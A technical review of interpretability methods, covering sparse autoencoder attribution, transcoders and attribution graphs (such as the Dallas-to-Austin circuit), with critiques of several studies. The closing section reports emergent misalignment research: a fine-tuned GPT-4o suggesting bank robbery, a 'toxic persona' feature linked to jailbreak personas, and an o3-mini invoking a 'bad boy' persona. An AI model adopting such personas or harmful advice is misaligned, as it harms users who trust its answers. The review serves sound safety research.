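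### Importance and direction

The table measures importance, meaning whether features with larger scores have larger effects, ignoring sign. A method can do this well and still get the direction of the effects wrong. Suppose three features have scores of 3, −2 and 1, and measured effects of −3, 2 and −1. The sizes match but every sign is wrong, so the rank correlation is 1 for importance and −1 for direction.

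On direction, the three methods had correlations between −0.16 and −0.03 across the two probes, none of them reliably different from zero. But the linear probe's own weights reached 0.41. This is odd, because the attribution scores for that probe are built from the same weights. The score for feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\left(\overline{x}_j - \mu_j\right)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight, $\overline{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation over 2,000 test sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the two averages should be nearly equal, and chance largely determines which is higher. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and averages of 1.02 and 1.05. Its score is 2 × (−0.03) = −0.06, although the feature pushes the probe towards "positive".

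The test of direction therefore had little chance of succeeding with these averaged scores, even if the probe had matched GPT-2 exactly. Scores for a single sentence avoid the problem because they compare the feature's activation in that sentence with its average. On 100 sentences, counting only active features, single-sentence SHAP scores for the linear probe had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. The single-sentence scores are better, but still a poor guide to what a feature does.

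### Inserted and deleted words

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits whose effect on sentiment they knew in advance. They added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only emotional word. They then checked whether each method ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature ranks above a random one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

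GPT-2's logit difference moved in the right direction for 77 per cent of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect. A simpler explanation is that they scored the edited sentence, where the features for the deleted word are probably off. If such a feature is usually off anyway, its average activation is close to zero, and so is its score. Comparing the edited sentence with the original would solve this, but the scores would then mostly repeat the changes in activation that the methods were supposed to find.

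These AUROC figures also measure how well a method finds features that changed, not features that affected the output. When the researchers ablated the features in the edited sentences, single-sentence SHAP scores correlated with the effects at 0.54 for insertions and 0.25 for deletions.

### Why gradients did better in another test

Marks and colleagues found that gradient estimates for SAE features in Pythia-70M were accurate outside the first MLP block and the early residual stream. The two studies ask different things of the scores:

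| | Marks and colleagues | Xie and Al-Moubayed |
|---|---|---|
| What the score explains | The model's preference between two verbs | A probe's judgment of a review |
| What the researchers measure | The same preference | GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" |
| How they change a feature | Give it its value from a second prompt | Raise it by a set amount |

In the first study, the gradient estimates the same quantity that the researchers then measure. In the second, even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail to predict effects on GPT-2, because a probe learns anything that helps it classify reviews, whether or not GPT-2 uses it. For example, a feature for the word "Oscar" might help the probe, because reviews that mention Oscars tend to be favourable, but have no influence on whether GPT-2 writes "wonderful".

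Templeton and colleagues also used gradients of the model's own logits to get the correlation of 0.8 they reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. The poor results with probes are therefore weak evidence against gradient attribution as circuit researchers use it. Scoring the same 116 features with the gradient of GPT-2's own logit difference would show how much of the mismatch comes from the probe.

### Features for a single token

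For most features, nobody knows in advance which output an edit should change. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested single-token features, for which the expected change is fairly clear. Such a feature responds to one word and its close variants, so removing it should lower that word's logit. They looked for features whose directions clearly resembled one token's embedding more than any other's, and subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active. As a control, they removed other features with similar activation strengths.

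Removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. The average effects were small, however, especially in early layers:

| Model and SAE | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
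| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |

A drop of 0.262 lowers the token's probability relative to the others by about 23 per cent, and a drop of 0.006 lowers it by less than 1 per cent. Early features may matter in other ways, since removing them disturbed later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing late features did.

Part of the result may follow from how the researchers chose the features. If a feature's direction already promotes "parents", subtracting it will tend to lower the logit of "parents" even if the model never uses the feature for anything else. Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison with controls that resembled token embeddings equally closely, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests. Their output measure is also unusual. A feature for "parents" is active on the word "parents", so they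 mostly measured whether the model predicted "parents" again as the next word. This provides little evidence about whether the feature helps the model predict "are".

The choice of SAE also affected the results. On the same two Gemma models and the same 627 tokens, BatchTopK features had slightly larger effects than Gemma Scope features, which use JumpReLU. But when the researchers changed only the selection rule, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features. The researchers suspect that other differences in training explain the first result. A "parents" feature from one SAE may therefore not have the same effect as a "parents" feature from another.

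The most striking contrast Cho and colleagues report, between Llama Scope and Gemma Scope features, is less certain. After they removed a Llama Scope feature, the token's rank stayed within about twice its original value 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for Gemma Scope features in Gemma 2. They conclude that other Llama Scope features compensate for the loss. But they measured the rank at the same layer, before later layers could respond, so a high percentage may only mean that the removed feature was weak. They also tested Llama Scope only on Llama-type models, so the difference could come from the models.

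### A feature that marks failure

Researchers often look for the cause of an error by comparing features between failed and successful runs. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, using 300 John-and-Mary prompts, of which GPT-2 small completed 79.7 per cent correctly. They compared the average activation of each of 24,576 features at layer 8. The top feature averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its automatic label was about cryptographic keys.

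The feature was responding to the word "keys". In 45 of the prompts, John gave Mary "the keys", and the model failed 42 of these. With the other seven objects, it failed 19 of 255. These counts are not enough to conclude that the model confused house keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

The researchers tested this idea by removing the feature for all 45 prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, a difference of one prompt. When they generated new sets of prompts from other random seeds, the model still failed on "the keys" at least 75 per cent of the time, but this feature ranked first in only one of five runs. Several other features had nearly the same association with failure, so they may carry the same information and make up for the loss of any one. The cause might also lie in an earlier layer.

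The scoring may also explain the result. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a completion as a failure if its first word was anything other than the correct name. In English, "the keys to" is often followed by "the house" or "the car", so the model may have written "the" without ever choosing the wrong person. Comparing the logits of the two names, as most studies of this task do, would show whether the model favored the wrong one.

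The SAE was not needed to predict the failures either. A classifier trained on its top 100 features had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.929 for one trained on the raw residual stream. The features made it easy to notice that the word "keys" was involved, which helps in forming a hypothesis, but sorting the failures by object would also have revealed this.

### Selective features with small effects

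Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found features that affect the output of GPT-2 small. He trained an SAE with 1,024 features on layer-9 activations from 2,000 John-and-Mary prompts. For each of 16 names, he found a feature that was much more active when that name was the correct answer than when it was the repeated name. Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference, normally nearly 4, by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was correct, and had almost no effect on other prompts.

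Removing 15 such features together left the model correct on 98 per cent of prompts. Munigety takes this as evidence that the model has other ways to reach the answer. But each feature mainly affects one name, so most of the 15 were irrelevant to any given prompt. The result shows that removing one feature for a name rarely changes the answer, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if every feature for that name were removed.

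He also compared each feature's effect with its selectivity, the ratio of its activation when the name is correct to its activation when the name is the repeated one. Across ten features the correlation was −0.56, so more selective features tended to have smaller effects:

| Feature for | Selectivity ratio | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
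| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

Ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship, and a correlation this large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. A ratio is also a poor measure here because it depends heavily on the smaller number. A feature with activations of 40 and 4 has a ratio of 10. If the 4 falls to 0.125, the ratio rises to 320, although the feature is no more active on the prompts where it matters. The data do show that a very high ratio doesn't guarantee a large effect.

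The difference between activation and effect was clearer when Munigety rewrote the prompts in the form "it was John who handed a card to". The ten features remained strongly active, with activations only 10 to 20 per cent lower, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the "Sid" feature, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. By contrast, patching the most important attention head restored almost as much of the logit difference as it had with the original prompts. A feature's activity in a new context therefore doesn't show that it still influences the output there.

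Arad and colleagues recommend selecting features by their effects when steering a model, which means changing its output by turning features up. A researcher explaining one output can also rank the candidate features by their measured effects, and should repeat the measurements when the wording changes.

### Features shared with written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before answering. Two studies use SAE features to test whether this reasoning reflects the computation that produces the answer.

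In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave Pythia models school maths problems, either alone or after three worked examples. They copied feature values from the run with examples into the run without them and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. The log-probability rose in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but in the 70-million-parameter model it did not rise reliably and often fell.

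In the larger model, however, randomly chosen features often raised it more than the features that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Alternatively, the gain may have little to do with particular features. Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, so the same position in the two lists of coefficients may not represent the same feature, and copying values from one list to the other has no clear meaning. The runs also differ in whether the prompt contains examples, so the copied values could convey the expected answer format as well as any reasoning.

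Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoid the first problem by using one SAE for both runs. The model answers a question directly, and then again after writing out its reasoning. The researchers call a feature shared if it is active at the answer position both times. They remove the shared features from the direct run and record how far the probability of the answer falls. They also try the reverse, replacing the whole activation with a reconstruction from the shared features alone:

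$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{shared only}} - p_{\text{zero}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{zero}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of the original answer, and $p_{\text{zero}}$ is that probability when the activation is set to zero. If the probability is 0.8 normally, 0.2 with the activation set to zero, and 0.8 with only the shared features, recovery is 1.

Averaged over five models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, recovery was 1.05 for shared features and 0.45 for equally many random features from the direct run. The average for random features hides very different results. These are the figures for LogiQA, a set of logic questions:

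| Model | Drop without shared features | Drop without the most active features | Recovery, shared | Recovery, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

In Llama, about 13 of the 18 features active in the direct run were shared. A random choice of 13 from those 18 would include about ten shared features, so it's unsurprising that random features did nearly as well as the shared ones. In the Qwen models, about 55 to 61 of 100 features were shared, and random features recovered almost nothing.

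Removing the same number of features, chosen only because they were the most active, lowered the answer's probability slightly more than removing the shared ones. So the shared features may matter because they make up much of the activation, rather than because the written reasoning also uses them. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing random unshared features, including sets chosen to remove a vector of similar length, and found that the probability dropped much less. But on LogiQA, all five models had fewer unshared features than shared ones on average, so a control often couldn't remove as many features as the main test did.

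Some of the shared features appear on nearly every question. Leaving out those shared on more than 90 per cent of questions did not change the drop in the Qwen models, but it reduced Llama's drop on LogiQA by 70 per cent. Most of the effect for Llama on LogiQA therefore came from features that any multiple-choice question would activate, whatever reasoning the model wrote. In the Qwen models, the effect does depend on the question. Replacing the random features with the most active ones could make the recovery test harder.

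## Graphs that trace features from input to output

Changing a feature can show that it matters, but not what made it active or which later features it acts through. To find out, researchers draw a graph for one prompt, with features as nodes and their influences on one another as edges. Most of the recent graphs use transcoders instead of SAEs.

### Why paths need transcoders

An SAE describes an activation, but not how the model computed it from the previous one. Suppose an SAE feature before an MLP block is active on plural nouns, and another after the block promotes plural verbs. To see how the first affects the second, we have to trace its effect through thousands of neurons inside the block. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so the strength of the connection between the two features changes with the input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation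 Graphs* (2024) points out that any fixed number for this strength is only a local approximation.

A transcoder imitates the block itself. Its encoder reads the block's input $x$, and its decoder predicts the block's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), training minimises the squared difference between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the block's real output, plus the original SAE's penalty on active features. Each feature reads from one direction and writes to another. If we ignore normalisation, the direct connection between two features at the same token position is a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier feature's write direction and the later feature's read direction. If this number is 0.5 and the earlier feature's activation is 4, the earlier feature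 adds 2 to the later feature's input on any prompt.

A neuron in an ungated MLP block also reads one direction and writes another, so this is an advantage only over SAE features. The case for transcoders over neurons depends on transcoder features being easier to interpret or fewer of them being active.

The evidence on whether transcoders or SAEs work better has shifted over time. In 2024, Google DeepMind found that transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the model's loss more than SAEs on MLP outputs did, with the same number of active features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, damaged the model's predictions less than SAEs did and had better label scores at all three dictionary sizes tested. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders and SAEs on a model whose MLP outputs are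 sums of known vectors. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its features were on average 53 per cent closer to the true vectors by cosine similarity.

The advantage of transcoder features over neurons is less clear. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are close copies of neurons, and the most active neurons explain most of the model's computation and are about as interpretable as transcoder features. The remaining transcoder features represent many additional concepts, but they vary between training seeds.

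### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic builds an attribution graph. They use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

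A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer. Models often strengthen the same information in many successive layers, so a per-layer graph contains a chain of near-identical features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the whole chain with one feature.

The researchers then build the graph for a prompt in five steps:

1. They replace every MLP output with the CLT's prediction. With the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, this replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. These were prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.
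2. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, as RelP does. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
3. They add an error node at each layer and token position to make up the difference between the CLT's prediction and the real MLP output. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly, whatever the quality of the CLT.
4. They compute the edges. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass from $t$ gives all its incoming edges.
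5. They prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

In the running example, a feature that promotes plural verbs might have these inputs on "The parents":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 50% |
| Groups treated as one, such as "team" | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 17% |
| The token "parents" | – | – | 0.5 | 8% |
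| Error | – | – | 1.5 | 25% |
| Total | | | 4 | 100% |

The edges add up to 4, which is the feature's activation if it exceeds the feature's threshold. For pruning, the researchers use the shares in the last column, which ignore signs, so a feature that works against the output also counts as influential. The influence of one node on another along a path is the product of the shares on that path. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, adding up paths of every length gives

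$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

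### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, which have no label and no incoming edges. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, averaged over nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

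Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If we give the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67. The completeness score is higher because it partly counts paths that start at an error node, which the replacement score excludes.

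Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for individual prompts, using transcoders with 10 million features in total:

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two scores come from a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", and the path lengths come from an analogy about capital cities. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the scores on a set of 260 prompts, more than any other change to the method did. More recent open-source cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B reach a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95, according to *CLT-Forge* (2026), but these scores come from different models and prompts.

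Ameisen and colleagues also tested neurons, and both kinds of transcoder were substantially better than neurons on reconstruction, number of active units and interpretability. But the researchers had set every neuron below a threshold to zero, and for the graphs they chose the threshold that made the remaining neurons about as interpretable as features. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the simplest baseline, tracing the graph through all the neurons.

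But that baseline would need a different score. With all the neurons included, there is no reconstruction error, so both scores would be 1 even if nobody could interpret any of them. A fair test would compare neurons and features in pruned graphs of equal size, as researchers have done for subject-verb agreement circuits.

Training a CLT also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. They found that CLTs trained with the same compute as per-layer transcoders were better on some measures and comparable on others.

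### Testing the edges

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph against the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence values was 0.72.

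Their method guarantees part of this agreement. They kept the attention weights frozen and fixed the MLP outputs over a range of layers, so a feature's direct effect within that range has to match its edge in the graph. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will lower B as predicted, so the experiment tests the graph by checking whether C also falls.

A broader check made the same change in the original model and the error-corrected replacement model. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged considerably over later layers. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results. The CLT's much higher replacement score therefore doesn't mean that it responds to changes much more like the original model does.

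### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attribution graph appears in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The prompt is an unfinished sentence that asks for the capital of the state Dallas is in, and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

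The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then activate features that promote "Austin". The shortcut runs from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features without passing through the Texas features.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them with interventions on the original model:

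| Intervention | Effect on other features | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" falls, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" falls, "Texas" barely changes | – |
| Suppress "say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | "Sacramento" |

The California features came from running the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Swapping them in for the Texas features is the most informative test because the hypothesis predicts a specific answer that general damage to the model is unlikely to produce. The swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer depends on the Texas step, since the shortcut also contributes.

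The researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, a stronger intervention than switching them off. These negative values never occur on real text. Ameisen and colleagues explain that switching features off often changes the output too little, probably because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model, so the test is partly independent of the transcoder. But the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses information about the state, but weaker evidence that it divides this information into the features in the graph.

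Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit without a transcoder. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same kind of question and scored its MLP neurons with RelP. They kept the 257 neurons whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the total for the five most likely tokens. From these, they picked 23 with relevant labels and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

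They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, produced the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 questions about different cities.

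Some neuron labels fit less well. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron has a label about words ending in "un". Multiplying active neurons is also a weaker test than swapping in California, because it doesn't predict one particular answer. The two studies used different models and hand-picked groups, so they can't show which units are better. But the neuron circuit shows that researchers can find an intermediate step like "Texas" without training a dictionary.

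Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. The Dallas graph is therefore more informative than a typical one.

### What the graphs leave out

Freezing the attention weights makes the edges easy to compute, but it hides why information moved from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An attention head attends to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer.

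The omission is worse in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The researchers' interventions also freeze attention, so they can't detect this part of the mechanism either. Path patching can detect it because it can follow effects through a head's queries.

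One partial solution is to retrain the model to use fewer attention connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies this to a prompt in which the model gives "small" as the opposite of "large". In the retrained model, five attention connections accounted for 80 per cent of the direct influence of the "large" features on the answer, few enough to work out which features had caused each one. The same analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated circuit. But the simpler graph explains the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

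Error nodes can also hide the cause of an output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the text.

Features that are off don't appear in the graph. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer, it may be because something switched the "can't answer" features off. To find this, a researcher has to suspect it first, then compare the prompt with one on which those features are active.

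### When a deep computation looks shallow

A CLT can also omit real steps of a computation, because its features can write directly to later layers. Researchers showed this with a small network they built by hand. Its four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, are each 1 or −1, and it determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$.

The first layer has four neurons, which compute $\text{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, $\text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$ and the same two expressions for $c$ and $d$. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0. If $a = b$, both give 0. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it gives 1 if $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$, and 0 otherwise.

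The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them were each active for one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph of this CLT would show one step from the inputs to the answer, although the real network takes two. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network learned the second step, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

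The penalty on active features encourages this shortcut. In Anthropic's version, it depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. Suppose the outputs of two layers each require a vector of length 1. Two separate features have a total length of 2, but one feature that writes both vectors has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. Training therefore favours the single feature, even if the model computes the second output from the first.

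There are early signs of the same problem in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while contributions in per-layer graphs were spread evenly across layers. This pattern doesn't prove that steps are missing, because a CLT that correctly merged repeated features would also have more active features in early layers.

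Gemma 2 2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and doing the same on an invented licence had a similar effect. The CLT graph had no matching features, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The interventions support the per-layer account, but nobody knows the model's true circuit, and memorisation may still contribute a lot.

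Ameisen and colleagues mention a similar risk. In the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer graph contains features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Researchers should therefore compare both kinds of graph before concluding that the model didn't use an intermediate step.

### Graphs made of SAE features

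Researchers can still build graphs from SAE features if they accept approximate edges. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes these edges simpler by training an SAE on each side of an MLP block so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) instead uses SAEs on the residual stream after every layer and estimates the edges between neighbouring layers with attribution patching.

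Kim and colleagues work with image classifiers that divide each image into hundreds of patches, which act as tokens. To keep the graph manageable, they average each feature over all the patches. They start with the features in the last layer that matter most to the chosen class, then work backwards, selecting the features in each layer with the strongest edges to those already selected. They also correct the gradients, which are noisy in these models.

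They measured circuit faithfulness at several circuit sizes, using 1,500 images and three models:

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, with both improvements | 61% | 43% | 32% |
| SAE features, basic method | 65% | 59% | 51% |
| SAE features, selected by their edges | 74% | 64% | 52% |
| SAE features, with corrected gradients as well | 94% | 85% | 82% |

Most of the gain came from the scoring method, specifically from correcting the gradients. But neurons still lagged well behind with the same improvements, so the choice of units mattered too. These neurons were probably coordinates of the residual stream, so the result is weak evidence about neurons inside MLP blocks. Because the method averages over patches, the graph also can't show where in the image a feature was active or how information moved between patches.

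### When a change alters which features are active

A graph of SAE features can also fail to predict which features will be active after an intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features. An ordinary attribution graph assumes that an intervention changes the strengths of the selected features but not which features are selected. In five pairs of public SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia models, switching off one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases.

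Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and three candidates score 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention at the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8:

| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary graph's prediction | 5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Actual coefficients afterwards | 5 | 0 | 2.9 |

The third feature has replaced the second in the top $k$. Li's margin graph predicts this replacement by adding the estimated change to the score of every feature, including inactive ones, and then selecting the top $k$ again. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

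But the margin graph predicted the model's output less accurately. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms in subject-verb agreement. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change.

In the example, the scores changed by only 0.2, but one coefficient fell by 3 and another rose by 2.9. The model's activation may have barely moved, in which case the SAE's reconstruction error must have changed to cancel most of this jump. Li's test kept the old error, so the predicted jump had too large an effect on the output. A feature that switches on after an intervention may therefore reflect the SAE's selection rule more than any large change in the model.

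The problem is much smaller for SAEs whose coefficients rise gradually from zero. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, the ordinary graph's median error was 0.075. CLTs use JumpReLU, which makes a coefficient jump when it crosses its threshold, so their graphs could have the same problem. However, Li tested only TopK and ReLU SAEs, and compared outputs on just one task with one pair of SAEs.

Researchers don't need either approximation for a few interventions. On an A100 processor, computing the exact coefficients for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds, while building and using the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

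Features near the cut-off also make graphs less reproducible. Li trained SAEs from different seeds and tried to rebuild one SAE's graph by combining features from another. With all of the second SAE's features available, this recovered 85 per cent of the original graph, measured by squared edge weights. With only its active features, it recovered 47 per cent. Adding back the 10 per cent of inactive features closest to the cut-off closed 73 per cent of the gap. If two SAEs give different graphs for the same prompt, a researcher should check the features just below the cut-off before concluding that the SAEs found different mechanisms.

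## Evidence from practical use

If a model starts giving malicious answers, its developers may want a tool to find a cause that nobody has thought of, to detect a concept they can already name, such as harmful intent, or to change the model's behaviour. An SAE can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, and the alternatives differ for each. Reading the training data might reveal an unexpected cause, a simple classifier can detect a known concept, and further training can change behaviour.

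### Finding what changed in a fine-tuned model

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for quick ways to make money, and a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggests robbing a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features, at a middle layer of GPT-4o, to find out why. Their procedure had four steps:

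1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning.
2. They kept about 1,000 features with large increases, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. They steered with each of these features by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation at every token, and had another model grade the answers.
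4. They kept the ten features that had the strongest control over misalignment and examined the texts that activated them.

The feature with the largest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Six of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the ones who would give such advice. These characters also behave badly in other ways.

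The steering step was essential, because a researcher who had stopped after ranking features by increase in activation would have studied the wrong ones. Of the ten features on the final list, the toxic persona feature ranked highest, at tenth, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

Wang and colleagues say that the SAE quickly gave them hypotheses to test, and that they made faster progress than with simpler ways of finding directions. This is their experience, not a controlled comparison. In another experiment, which didn't rely on an SAE, they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. That text could have suggested the same hypothesis about personas, but it wouldn't have given them a direction inside GPT-4o for testing it.

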